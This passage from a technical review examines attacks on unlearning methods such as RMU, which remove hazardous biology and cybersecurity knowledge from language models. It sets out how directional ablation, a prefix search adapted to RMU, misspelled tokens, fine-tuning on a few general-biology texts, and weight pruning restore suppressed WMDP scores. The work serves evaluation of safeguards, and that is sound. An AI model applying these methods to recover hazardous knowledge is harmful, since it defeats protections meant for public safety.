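Arditi and Chughtai's attack and the strongest version of the ETH Zurich and Princeton attack use the original model to find the direction. Zephyr-7B is public, but a developer who unlearned a model before releasing its weights would presumably keep the original private, and attackers could not then run either attack as described.

Łucki and colleagues also tried estimating the directions from the unlearned model alone. They replaced the original model's activations on hazardous prompts with the unlearned model's activations on harmless text, assuming that RMU leaves these clean. For the harmless text, they tried Wikipedia text from Wikitext and questions from MMLU. They first had to discard a few tokens with extreme activations, such as the marker that opens the text, because these would have distorted the averages. The table shows the RMU model's scores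 after the attack for each source of clean activations.

| Source of clean activations | Biology | Recovered share | Cybersecurity | MMLU (biology model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext, unlearned model | 52.5% | 66% | 37.3% | 52.4% |
| MMLU questions, unlearned model | 54.6% | 72% | 39.3% | 53.7% |
| Hazardous questions, original model | 64.9% | 101% | 41.2% | 56.8% |

An attacker who has only the unlearned model can therefore do about as well in biology as Arditi and Chughtai did with both the unlearned and original models, but MMLU falls by three to five points. This drop is expected, because the difference between the average activations on hazardous biology and on encyclopedia articles contains the injected direction and also whatever normally distinguishes biology from other subjects. Projecting that out probably removes signals the model uses. With the original model, both averages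 come from the same questions, so the subject cancels.

A cruder method of finding the direction was less reliable. Łucki and colleagues pooled activations from the original and unlearned models and took the first principal component, the direction along which the pooled vectors vary most. Projecting it out raised the RMU model's biology score to 53.7% with the chat format but only to 34.1% without the format. An ablation can therefore fail just because the tester estimated the direction badly or used the wrong prompt format, so negative results from this kind of test call for caution.

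### Directional ablation on other models

All these results concern one released model. The small 2026 study cited in the first section repeated Arditi and Chughtai's attack on an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on five versions made with other unlearning methods. These included ILU-RMU, a modified RMU, and IDK-AP, which trains a model to respond that it doesn't know. Before unlearning, Llama scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

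| Method | Recovered share | Before attack | Best score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64% | 26.6% | 56.4% |
| ILU-RMU | 61% | 34.3% | 57.9% |
| RMU | 57% | 28.0% | 53.9% |
| IDK-AP | 19% | 34.9% | 42.1% |

The remaining two models, which used variants of gradient ascent and NPO, showed no confirmed recovery. As a control that the 2024 work lacks, the author also projected out random directions and a matched direction constructed in the same way. Neither caused significant recovery, so removing just any direction does not raise the score. MMLU stayed flat under the real attack. The NPO result is weak evidence because that model produces incoherent text whatever the prompt. For some methods, the author tried 16 configurations and reported the best, which favours the attack.

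RMU's 57% on Llama leaves a gap of 43%, larger than the 29% that Arditi and Chughtai found on Zephyr-7B. This may not mean that part of the unlearning is deep in Llama, because the study used Arditi and Chughtai's form of the attack. That form fell 10 points short on Zephyr-7B until Łucki and colleagues gave each layer its own direction, so a similar shortfall is to be expected here. The 57% alone doesn't show how much of the missing 43% the RMU version of Llama has really lost.

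Given the parallel with DPO, the author also tested whether unlearning works through the same direction as refusal. The ILU-RMU model refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, and projecting out its refusal direction reduced this to 0%. The biology score did not improve, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. At least in that model, the direction that blocks biology knowledge differs from the refusal direction, so an evaluator who removes only the refusal direction would wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

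## Why the jailbreak search failed, and the version that worked (from August 2024)

Directional ablation changes a model's activations, but Li and colleagues had claimed robustness to jailbreaks, which change only the prompt. Their evidence was one experiment in which GCG failed on two prompts. In August 2024 a group based mainly at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology attributed this failure to a strength of RMU. A month later Łucki and colleagues attributed it to a weakness of GCG and built a version of the search that worked.

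### Why the gradients went flat

GCG relies on gradients to choose its token replacements. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, worked out what happens to those gradients in an RMU model. They assume that training has achieved its objective, so that at the chosen layer every token of a hazardous prompt has the activation

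h = c·u + ε,

where c·u is RMU's fixed random target and ε is a small error. The later layers receive the prompt only through h. By the chain rule, then,

change in loss per token swap = (change in loss per change in h) × (change in h per token swap).

The target c·u is the same for every prompt, so it adds nothing to the last factor, and only ε can vary with the wording. As ε shrinks towards zero, the gradient for every token does too, which leaves GCG with almost nothing to guide its choice of replacements.

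Huu-Tien and colleagues concluded that RMU protects a model by making the attacker miscalculate, and they cited the failed GCG experiment as support. They also measured two of the effects their analysis predicts. When the RMU version of Zephyr-7B wrote replies to 3,260 WMDP questions, its top-ranked token usually had a lower score than the original model's, which means the RMU model was less confident. When they trained RMU with a larger c, the activations on hazardous text pointed almost exactly along u, with cosine similarities close to 1.

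The derivation explains well why a search would stall, but it is not evidence that the model has lost any knowledge. The gradient would be equally flat whatever facts the later layers stored, as long as the activations were pinned to c·u.

The assumption is also too strong for the RMU model that Li and colleagues released. Directional ablation brought the right answers back, so ε must contain usable information about the question, which is consistent with the high cosine similarities. In the two-number example from the previous section, adding RMU's junk changed the activation from (2, 1) to (8, 9). The cosine similarity between (8, 9) and the junk direction is 0.997, yet subtracting the junk returns exactly (2, 1).

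In practice the gradient is therefore probably weak and misleading, rather than zero. Each later layer rescales its input to a standard length. In the example, the junk lengthened the activation from about 2.2 to 12, so rescaling would shrink the question's part of it more than fivefold. That part remains, but a token swap has much less effect on what the later layers compute.

### A search aimed at the wrong thing

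The search failed partly because of flat gradients and partly because of where GCG puts its string. In a language model, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. GCG normally adds its string after the request, so the string can't affect the activations of the hazardous words. RMU's disruption starts at the first such word and continues through every later token, including those of the added string.

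GCG's goal of eliciting a compliant opening was also unsuitable, because such an opening helps only if the model continues the answer. Łucki and colleagues tested this by giving the RMU model a question and the beginning of a correct answer. The model still produced broken text, however much of the answer they supplied. GCG could have elicited a compliant opening on every prompt without getting a usable reply, and they concluded that a straightforward application of it was "doomed to fail".

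Łucki and colleagues saw the same thing in ordinary conversation. When they asked the RMU model how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice on washing hands, then misspelled a word, wandered off the subject and ended in repeated fragments. They suggest a feedback loop in which a mildly sensitive word causes a little disruption, the reply then brings in more such words, and each one adds to the disruption. An attack on RMU therefore has to stop the disruption from starting, and getting the model to agree to answer does not do that.

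### Adaptive RMU

Huu-Tien and colleagues also used their analysis to improve RMU. They kept the target length c of 6.5 that Li and colleagues had used to train the released Zephyr model, and applied RMU at each layer from the third to the last. It worked at layers 3 to 10 and largely failed from layer 11 onwards. Activations get longer as they pass through the model, and in the later layers those on hazardous text were already longer than 6.5 before training. They did not change during training, and the loss did not converge.

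Their variant, Adaptive RMU, replaces the constant c with a length that depends on the text:

forget loss = average over hazardous texts x of ‖h(x) − β·‖h₀(x)‖·u‖²,

where h₀(x) is the original model's activation and β is a constant. With β = 5, the value they report, the target is always five times as long as the original activation, at whatever layer the developer chooses. The second part of the objective, which preserves behaviour on the retain set, stays the same. The developer still has to find β by trial, but no longer needs to search for a new length at each layer.

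Averaged over layers 11 to 31, Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy by a further 15.6% in biology and 9.6% in cybersecurity compared with RMU. At layer 7, where RMU already worked, the gain was smaller:

| Zephyr-7B | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 28.8% | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |

Guessing should score 25% on the biology questions, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so Adaptive RMU has brought the model down to chance. RMU had left only about four points above chance to remove. Researchers still use the method for comparison, for instance in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

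A lower WMDP score doesn't make the unlearning harder to undo, though. Adaptive RMU changes how far it pushes the activations but still pushes them along one fixed random direction, so directional ablation should have the same target as before. A standard GCG search would presumably stall again, for the reason Huu-Tien and colleagues gave, and would again show little about what the model had lost.

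### The lesson from image classifiers

Security researchers had already seen this problem in image recognition. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels very slightly, and usually finds the changes by following gradients. Some proposed defences stopped the standard attacks mainly by making the gradients useless. They looked robust until someone designed an attack for the specific defence, which could mean using a different loss or getting gradients from a similar model without the defence.

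Łucki and colleagues cite this history to argue that only adaptive attacks can fairly test a defence. Among other work, they cite a 2017 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who got past ten methods for detecting altered images, and a 2020 paper on adaptive attacks by Florian Tramèr (also a co-author of the Łucki study) and others. They warn that unlearning by noise can look more robust than it is when tested with GCG, because the standard version of the search works poorly when there is noise in the residual stream.

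Huu-Tien and colleagues describe the same flat gradients as a defence. That is reasonable if a defence only has to make attacks harder, since flat gradients stop a common attack tool from working. But a search that fails for lack of a gradient is weak evidence for Li and colleagues' stronger claim that attacks could not recover the knowledge.

### The adapted search

Łucki and colleagues started from a newer relative of GCG and adapted it to RMU. They put the added text before the question instead of after it, so that it could affect how the model processes the hazardous words. They searched for a prefix that brings the RMU model's activations close to those of the original Zephyr-7B in the layers that RMU training had changed. The search measures the mismatch over both the question and the reply, and gives the early part more weight because the disruption persists once it has started. In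 effect, the prefix is meant to keep the model from recognising the hazardous subject at all.

This goal also avoids the flat gradient, at least in part. The standard loss depends on the model's output, so its gradient has to pass through all the later layers, which receive scrambled input. The new loss compares activations in the layers where the scrambling begins.

The search used only six WMDP questions, chosen because the original model answered them correctly and the unlearned model did not. Łucki and colleagues then put the same prefix before every test question. They also ran the search against their NPO and DPO models.

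| Model | Biology before | Biology after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 70% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 47% |
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9% | 49.0% | 58% |

Like ablation, the attack did not change the weights and was the same for every question, so it can't have supplied the answers. The six questions used in the search are under half a percent of the test, so they can't explain the gain. The NPO result is weaker evidence because it only matches the score from always picking the longest option.

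The prefixes were only partly universal. With the questions in Zephyr's chat format, the RMU model reached 51.4%, against 63.5% for the original model. But some prefixes worked only with the chat format or only without it, and the same prefix could score 51.4% with the format and 31.2% without it. In cybersecurity, the RMU model rose from 27.7% to 35.3%, recovering about half of the small loss. The finished prefix is plain text, but finding it takes more than ordinary access, because the search uses the original model and the unlearned model's gradients.

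Łucki and colleagues found a second way to exploit the same weakness. They altered the spelling of words in the questions so that the model would split them into unusual tokens. When they chose the words arbitrarily, the model seemed more willing to discuss hazardous subjects, but its WMDP score barely changed. When they used the model's activations to find where RMU's disruption began and chose the words accordingly, the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original Zephyr on the same altered questions.

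### Letters without conversation

The 53.9% is accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the model's written replies did not always improve with it. Łucki and colleagues tested this with 24 prefixes of varying success. With each prefix, they had the RMU model write short replies to the WMDP questions, then measured the perplexity of those replies under the original Zephyr. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a given model, so garbled text scores higher than fluent text.

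Up to a WMDP score of about 40%, prefixes that gave higher scores also tended to give more fluent replies. Above that, this relationship no longer held. With the chat format, the highest-scoring prefixes did not necessarily produce the most fluent text, and scores varied widely among the prefixes that did. Łucki and colleagues report that it was fairly easy to find a prefix that made the RMU model answer coherently, but the answers were often wrong.

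So the attack did not reliably restore the RMU model's ability to explain hazardous biology to a user, which limits the practical danger of the prefixes. This result also counts against the original GCG test, in which Li and colleagues judged success by reading free text. If a search had restored much of the model's ability to pick the right answer but left its replies illegible, they would have recorded a failure. They could also have counted a confident, fluent and false reply as a successful jailbreak.

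### Tests that use only prompts

The adapted search produces text, but it is a white-box attack that needs access to the model's internals. Other researchers tested whether someone without that access could get past RMU by wording prompts differently. In November 2024, Doshi and Stickland (*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*) tried few-shot prompts, which put several answered questions from unrelated subjects, such as elementary mathematics, before the real one. They also rewrote the questions as poems or in simpler language, and translated them. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods under similar rewordings and also put irrelevant filler text before the questions. Che, Casper and colleagues (*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, 2025) used five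 off-the-shelf prompt attacks, including GCG, on eight methods.

The table sets their best biology results against RMU beside the adapted search.

| Study | Model | Attack | Original | RMU | After attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Search adapted to RMU | 64.4% | 29.9% | 53.9% | 70% |
| Che and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Best of five standard attacks | 70% | 26% | 34% | 18% |
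| Jang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Best of 18 rewordings | 66.5% | 30.7% | 34.2% | 10% |
| Doshi and Stickland | Zephyr-7B | Best few-shot or reworded prompt | 66.3% | 14.6% | 29.3% | 28% |

Doshi and Stickland's apparent doubling of the RMU model's score is mostly an effect of how they scored it. They scored the answer the model wrote and counted a question without a proper answer as wrong. An RMU model often writes something other than a letter, so it can score far below the 25% that guessing would give. Jang and colleagues tested the same released model and got 14.3% when they scored its written answers and 30.2% when they used the probabilities it gave the answer letters.

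Doshi and Stickland also reported accuracy on only the questions the model answered, which separates the two effects. Before the attack, the RMU model answered about 37% of the questions and got 39.1% of those right. With the questions translated into Hindi, their most effective prompt, it answered about 91% and got 32.1% of those right. The translation made the model answer more often but no more accurately. Its final score of 29.3% is about what the letter-probability rule gives with no attack, so the 28% in the table is not evidence of recovered knowledge. Their Llama 3 model went from 10.8% to 21.3%, which is still below chance.

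The paper's abstract reports score increases of more than tenfold, but those came from LLMU, another unlearning method, not RMU. On Llama 3, LLMU cut the biology score to 3.0%, and translating the questions into Hindi raised it to 37.4%, well above chance.

Jang and colleagues avoided the scoring problem, and their rewordings recovered little. The RMU version of Zephyr scored between about 26% and 34%, and an RMU version of Llama 3 never exceeded 28.3%. Adding filler text in Hindi did raise the score of a model treated with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) from about 30% to 57%, so RMU seems to resist simple changes of wording better than ELM. Łucki and colleagues had also tried paraphrase, translation and examples in the prompt, without significant success.

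Jang and colleagues went further and described RMU as robust knowledge removal. That can't be right for the Zephyr model, because they tested the same released model from which Łucki and colleagues had already recovered the full biology score by ablation. A more defensible reading is that RMU detects hazardous subjects well enough to keep working when a prompt is reworded, since one about a virus has the same subject when it is translated or rewritten as a poem.

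The model and the scoring rule were the same, so attack strength explains most of the difference between Jang and colleagues' 34.2% and the 53.9% from the adapted search. Jang and colleagues wrote their prompts without any information from inside the model, while Łucki and colleagues used its activations and gradients and designed the search around how RMU works.

The result from Che and colleagues is harder to compare, because they trained their own RMU model from Llama 3. They optimised each attack to work on any question, but designed none specifically for RMU. The best one raised the RMU model's score by 8 points. The best one against the original Llama model raised its score by 5 points, from 70% to 75%, so part of the 8-point gain may come from better test-taking rather than recovered knowledge. The strongest attack on the RMU model's activations or weights reached 57%. Che and colleagues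 argue that a failed prompt attack can only give a lower bound on what a model will do, noting that there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

### An evolving prompt attack

A newer method, *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, February 2026), adapts its prompts without looking inside the model. It has one language model write many variants of a question, scores how far each variant leads the unlearned model to reveal the answer, and starts the next round from the best ones. The search could try up to 4,220 prompts for each question, and it counted as a success if any of them worked.

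Rybak and colleagues report success rates of 31% to 93% on a sample of 100 WMDP biology questions, but RMU was not among the six methods they tested there. They attacked RMU only on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about fictional authors. The RMU model, a small Llama, revealed the answer to 0.25% of the questions when asked plainly and to 1.75% when asked a thousand times. The evolving search raised this to 16.5%. Only one of the seven methods in that test resisted the search better.

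These rates are not comparable with accuracy on WMDP, where a model gets one attempt at each question. The model that writes the prompts also receives the correct answer, so it might hint at that answer or steer the unlearned model towards it. This is especially worrying for multiple-choice questions, where the attacker only needs to make one letter more probable than the others. To interpret the 16.5% as recovered knowledge, we would want to know how often the same search succeeds on a model that never learned the invented facts.

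Of these tests, the prompt-only ones come closest to what the API customer Li and colleagues had in mind could do. RMU's record on WMDP against such a customer is fairly good. But an attacker can develop an attack on one model and use it on another. When Łucki and colleagues gave the altered questions they had made for Zephyr to an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger open model, Mixtral's accuracy improved by up to 29%. Someone could therefore prepare prompts on a public RMU model and use them on a hosted one without seeing the hosted model's weights.

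## A few fine-tuning examples restore the score (from June 2024)

Anyone who downloads a model, or pays for a company's fine-tuning service, can not only prompt it but also change its weights by training it further. Li and colleagues' fine-tuning test was ambiguous because the training text may have taught the model the material again. From June 2024, other researchers avoided this ambiguity by fine-tuning on text that did not contain the answers.

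A model that never learned which of four options is correct will still have to guess after training on unrelated text. If an unlearned model answers correctly after the same training, the answer must already have been in its weights, and the training only made it usable again. Łucki and colleagues say the training text should have very little mutual information with the knowledge being tested, meaning that the text reveals very little about it. As with the other attacks, part of a gain may come from better test-taking.

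### Relearning from public articles

Hu, Fu and colleagues called this kind of attack benign relearning in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024). Their attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model but has neither the original model nor the whole forget set. For WMDP, they picked 15 questions, looked up public articles on the same subjects, and had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general background. They then used a language model to filter out any passage that revealed a correct answer.

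The researchers tested Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B after unlearning with five methods, including gradient ascent and NPO but not RMU. They removed the answer options from 70 WMDP questions, let each model write its own answer, and had a GPT-4 judge score the answers from 1 to 10. In one set of runs on Zephyr, the original model averaged 5.92. Three of the unlearning methods reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.7, and relearning raised it to between 5.1 and 5.2, recovering 83% to 85% of the lost score. In one example, training on two public articles about influenza turned a garbled reply into one that the judge scored as highly as the original model's.

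Free-text questions prevent a model from scoring by guessing the correct letter, but the judge's score mostly reflects how relevant a reply is to the question. A fluent but wrong answer could score well, and Łucki and colleagues found that attacked models produce such answers.

Hu and colleagues ran a control on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about fictional authors. After they trained an unlearned model on one book by each author, it recovered up to 40% of the authors' other titles. A model that had never learned about these authors recovered none after the same training, so the training text did not supply the titles.

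They also tested when relearning works, using a model that had memorised lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" kept recurring. After unlearning the lists, they retrained the model on passages that stopped at "Anthony". If the pair had occurred seven times in each list, enough retraining brought "Mark" back every time, but if it had occurred once, "Mark" never came back. Retraining on English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in 100% of cases, on lists of women's names in 20%, and on gibberish in 9%. Training on one thing seems to restore knowledge of another only if the original model had linked them closely.

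In a separate experiment on RMU, Hu and colleagues easily restored multiple-choice answers but could not get the model to complete sentences as it had before. This limits what one can conclude from the other RMU results in this section, almost all of which are multiple-choice scores.

### Ten texts on general biology

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on between 5 and 1,000 examples. These came from the biology forget set, Wikitext, or general biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected as a retain set but not used for RMU. The table gives WMDP biology scores, with the recovered share in brackets. The original model scored 64.4%.

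| Fine-tuning text | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| 10 general biology examples | 61.6% (92%) | 52.7% (66%) | 57.0% (80%) |
| 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 general biology examples fully restored all three models' WMDP scores. Fine-tuning on ten of those examples lowered MMLU by less than two points, so the models kept their general ability.

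The result for RMU is hard to explain as new learning. The model answered about 400 more questions correctly after training on ten excerpts totaling fewer than 10,000 words. The excerpts came from papers that are separate from the forget set by design, and they could not have covered more than a few of those questions.

Practice at multiple-choice tests is also an unlikely explanation for the recovery. Łucki and colleagues trained the RMU model on ordinary text from the papers, but trained the NPO and DPO models on multiple-choice questions made from the same sources. Practice may have helped NPO and DPO, but RMU recovered the most without it. RMU's score of 61.6% is also far above the 46% scored by always choosing the longest option.

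Whether RMU is the easiest model to restore depends partly on the prompt format. When Łucki and colleagues used Zephyr's chat format and five forget-set examples, the RMU model reached 60.3% and the DPO model 60.7%. In cybersecurity, five forget-set examples raised the RMU model's score from 27.7% to 41.7%, recovering about 94% of the small drop that unlearning caused.

### How unrelated the text can be

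The abstract of the ETH Zurich and Princeton paper calls the ten examples "unrelated". They are unrelated to the answers but still come from biology. Wikitext is a stricter test because it overlaps only minimally with hazardous biology. Łucki and colleagues plotted a curve for Wikitext over the same range of sample sizes, but their discussion quotes scores only for the two sets of biology text.

Other work suggests that fine-tuning on text from outside the field is much less effective. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a study of variants of representation misdirection, the family of methods that includes RMU, reports that a few samples from the forget set or from related text fully restored the lost knowledge, while irrelevant samples did not. Che and colleagues included fine-tuning on Wikitext among their attacks. Across their 65 models, its pattern of success and failure was much like that of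 prompt attacks that don't use gradients, and unlike that of fine-tuning on biology papers. However, in July 2024 a WMDP co-author had passed on a report that a little unrelated text could restore WMDP performance.

If fine-tuning on Wikitext failed to restore the score, a company that sells fine-tuning could conclude that customers who train on ordinary business data are unlikely to undo RMU by accident. That result would not show that the knowledge is gone, since fine-tuning on related text brings it back.

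### Training on some facts and testing on others

Five forget-set examples could contain an answer or two, and a larger sample could contain many, which had limited how much fine-tuning researchers could use in an attack before it began to teach the model the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way around this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, based on work done at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

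They began by defining removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the weights of a model trained in a world where Y is the answer, and U the unlearning method. U removes the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information. In other words, someone who inspects the unlearned weights learns nothing about which answer was true. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the year had been 1949 instead, the unlearned weights should look no different, apart from the randomness of training.

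Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They unlearn a set of facts, split it at random into T and V, fine-tune the unlearned model on T, and test it on V. If the facts in V can't be inferred from those in T, any knowledge of V must have been in the weights before fine-tuning. Training on T can still improve the score on V, because the model may have learned to suppress the entire set, and undoing the suppression for T may undo it for V too.

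The method needs facts that are independent of one another, but some WMDP questions are near-duplicates and others test the same skill with different details. So Deeb and Roger filtered the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785 and divided them into five groups of 157, using four as T and one as V. They also applied the method to the years of major 20th-century events and to groups of MMLU subjects that have little in common.

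They unlearned these facts from Llama 3 8B with RMU and two other methods. One of the others, gradient difference, raises the model's loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and the second trains the model on wrong answers. For their main results, they kept only runs in which accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5%. They measured success with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after training on T).

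For facts the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% for every method, including RMU. The paper gives RMU's separate accuracies only in graphs. The attack also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released.

A recovery rate makes an attack look more successful than a recovered share does, because it doesn't subtract the unlearned model's score. Suppose the original model scores 60% and the unlearned model scores 25%, the same as guessing. The recovery rate is then 42% before any attack. A recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 53%, which is a recovered share of 79%, still a large recovery.

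Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the 20th-century events until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, and fine-tuning on T still restored high accuracy on V. RMU therefore failed to remove the facts even when it was allowed to damage the model's other abilities. They also taught the model invented birthdays for invented people and then unlearned them with each of the three methods. The recovery rate remained high with RMU, while the other two methods kept it below 35%, which is not far from what guessing would give.

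As a control, a model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T. With four options and so few questions, that is close to guessing, so training on one set of birthdays gave the model almost no information about the other.

There is no such control for WMDP, because the original Llama model already knew much of the material. Training on 628 WMDP questions might also teach a model to favour the longest option. The historical dates avoid this problem because every option is a year, and fine-tuning also restored accuracy on them to near its original level. Deeb and Roger reported the best result from several training settings, which slightly favours the attack.

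A failed attack would be harder to interpret. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, recovering the facts in T might not recover those in V. Deeb and Roger tried to construct a difficult case by hiding some people's birthdays while training the model to keep giving other people's. This lowered accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 35%, and their attack raised it back to 83%.

### Eight methods and a handful of steps

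Che and colleagues presented tests of eight unlearning methods at a workshop in 2024 and followed with a longer study in 2025. They applied each method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then tried six attacks on the activations or weights. Fine-tuning was especially effective. The table gives results for five of the methods, along with scores on MT-Bench, the conversation test, where the original model scored 7.8 out of 10. ELM trains a model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge. Representation rerouting comes from the circuit-breaking project that extended RMU. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

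| Method | Biology before | After best attack | Recovered share | MT-Bench before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 102% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 93% | 1.3 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 91% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 70% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 19% | 1.2 |

The recovered share was 84% to 88% for the other three methods. RMU resisted recovery better here than every method except TAR, whereas in the Zephyr experiments it was the easiest to restore of the three methods tested. The two studies used different base models and attacks, so there is no reason to expect the same ranking. The 57% is a lower bound on what the RMU model in this study retained.

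TAR's resistance is weak evidence of robust unlearning, because the TAR model could barely hold a conversation. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the same pattern for Llama-3.1-8B. After a relearning attack, models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, while RMU regained 27 points and Adaptive RMU 30, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. A model that has lost most of its general abilities will also be bad at relearning, and a tester who looks only at the WMDP score could mistake this for robust unlearning.

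Che and colleagues state that fine-tuning for 16 or fewer gradient steps (updates of the weights) on at most 128 examples reliably reversed the best unlearning methods, although their own list of runs includes several with 25 or 50 steps and 400 examples. Even a single step on 64 general biology papers raised the WMDP score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

The results also matter for models whose weights are not public. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning raised the biology score at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. It also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 as a private prompt attack developed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Che and colleagues suggest that developers use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might extract. A developer who had done this with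 RMU would have had a warning that the failed GCG search did not provide.

### Deleting weights

Łucki and colleagues also recovered knowledge by pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. Pruning only removes weights, so it can't teach the model anything.

They estimated how much each weight mattered for the WMDP forget set and for MMLU, then deleted the weights that were important for the first but not the second. For RMU, these were 0.9% of all weights. Deleting them raised the biology score from 29.9% to 54.0%, recovering 70% of the score lost to unlearning, and lowered the MMLU score by 0.6 points. The cybersecurity score rose to 41.8%, recovering about 95% of the loss.

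The other two models needed more deletion and recovered less. Removing 2.0% of the NPO model's weights raised its biology score to 40.4%, which is below the longest-option rule's score. Removing 2.4% of the DPO model's weights raised its score to 50.4%.

Łucki and colleagues describe the procedure as a search for neurons that store hazardous knowledge. Deleting the neurons it found raised the score, though deleting neurons that store this knowledge should lower it. This is probably because, in an unlearned model, the weights with the most influence on hazardous text are the ones that suppress the answers. In the RMU model, these would be the weights that write the junk vector.

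### Why so small a change is enough

RMU's changes sit in three layers, and after the last of them the activation of a hazardous token is roughly

h = h₀ + a·r,

where h₀ is the original model's activation, r is the junk direction and a is the amount of junk. To restore the model, training only has to make a small. It doesn't have to rebuild h₀, which is already there, or the later layers, which RMU left unchanged.

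Fine-tuning on text that sets off the junk reduces a almost automatically. The training loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token, so scrambled activations make it very high, and reducing a is the quickest way to lower it. Since the same direction r affects every hazardous token, nearly all the tokens in an example push the same weights the same way, and the improvement carries over to questions the example doesn't cover. Teaching 400 missing facts would require a separate change for each.

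The mathematics of the weights points the same way. Let W be the matrix of weights through which a layer's MLP writes to the residual stream. Directional ablation replaces it with

W − r(rᵀW),

so the correction is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, the simplest change a matrix can undergo. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation), a cheap method that freezes the original weights and learns a correction made of a small number of such products. A LoRA correction can therefore express the ablation exactly. That fine-tuning learns something close to it is an inference from the form of the two edits, not a measurement.

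This account also explains why the subject of the training text matters. RMU used Wikitext as its retain set, so a is close to zero there and the loss does little to change it. Most of a general biology paper probably doesn't trigger the junk either, given Li and colleagues' measurements on Yi-34B. But the disruption persists after the first hazardous word, so one mention of a dangerous microbe would be enough to produce hundreds of disrupted tokens for the model to learn from.

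The same ten examples restored less of the score after unlearning with NPO or DPO, which spread their effects over many layers and so have no single term to shrink. Hu and colleagues could relearn the multiple-choice answers after RMU without knowing which layer it had corrupted, but their attack worked much better when they knew the layer.

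## Does a regained score mean the knowledge was still there (2025)

All the recovery results so far depend on the inference that if a change that seems too small to teach any biology raises the WMDP score, the knowledge must have been in the weights. In June 2025, Feng, Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the UK AI Security Institute challenged this inference in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They argued that some recovery tests put new information into the model, and that results can change completely depending on how the tester asks the questions. In their view, current tests can make unlearning look either worse or better than it is.

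### Can a test teach the answers?

To study fine-tuning on material a model couldn't already know, Feng and colleagues used Phi-1.5, a small language model released before the TOFU benchmark. They made 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 fictional authors, trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose significantly. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would have concluded that the model still knew the authors.

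Some of the rise on TOFU may be inference, because there are ten questions about each author and one can help answer another unless the split keeps each author's questions together. The rest probably comes from patterns in the questions, such as how correct options tend to be worded. Deeb and Roger ran a similar control on invented birthdays, where every option is a year, and their model scored close to chance. The risk of a misleading rise therefore depends on the questions, and WMDP is probably closer to TOFU than to the birthdays because its correct options are long.

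O'Brien and colleagues trained two of their models, one built on ordinary data and one on data that excluded dual-use biology, on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from unrelated or filtered subjects. Both models' accuracy on the 868 WMDP biology questions without obvious shortcuts rose by about two points. The gain from this practice is small beside the 20 to 35 points that attacks on RMU recover. But both models had already seen a lot of similar material, and practice might help more on the questions that do have shortcuts.

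The critique of prompt attacks rests on a calculation. Choosing one of four letters takes 2 bits of information, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 32,000 takes about 15. Feng and colleagues compared the information needed to answer 55% of the biology questions with the information that the 100-token prefix of Łucki and colleagues can hold:

answers: 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

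prefix: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The prefix is therefore long enough to contain the answers. It needs to hold only 40% of them, or about 1,040 bits, for a model that guesses the rest to score 55%.

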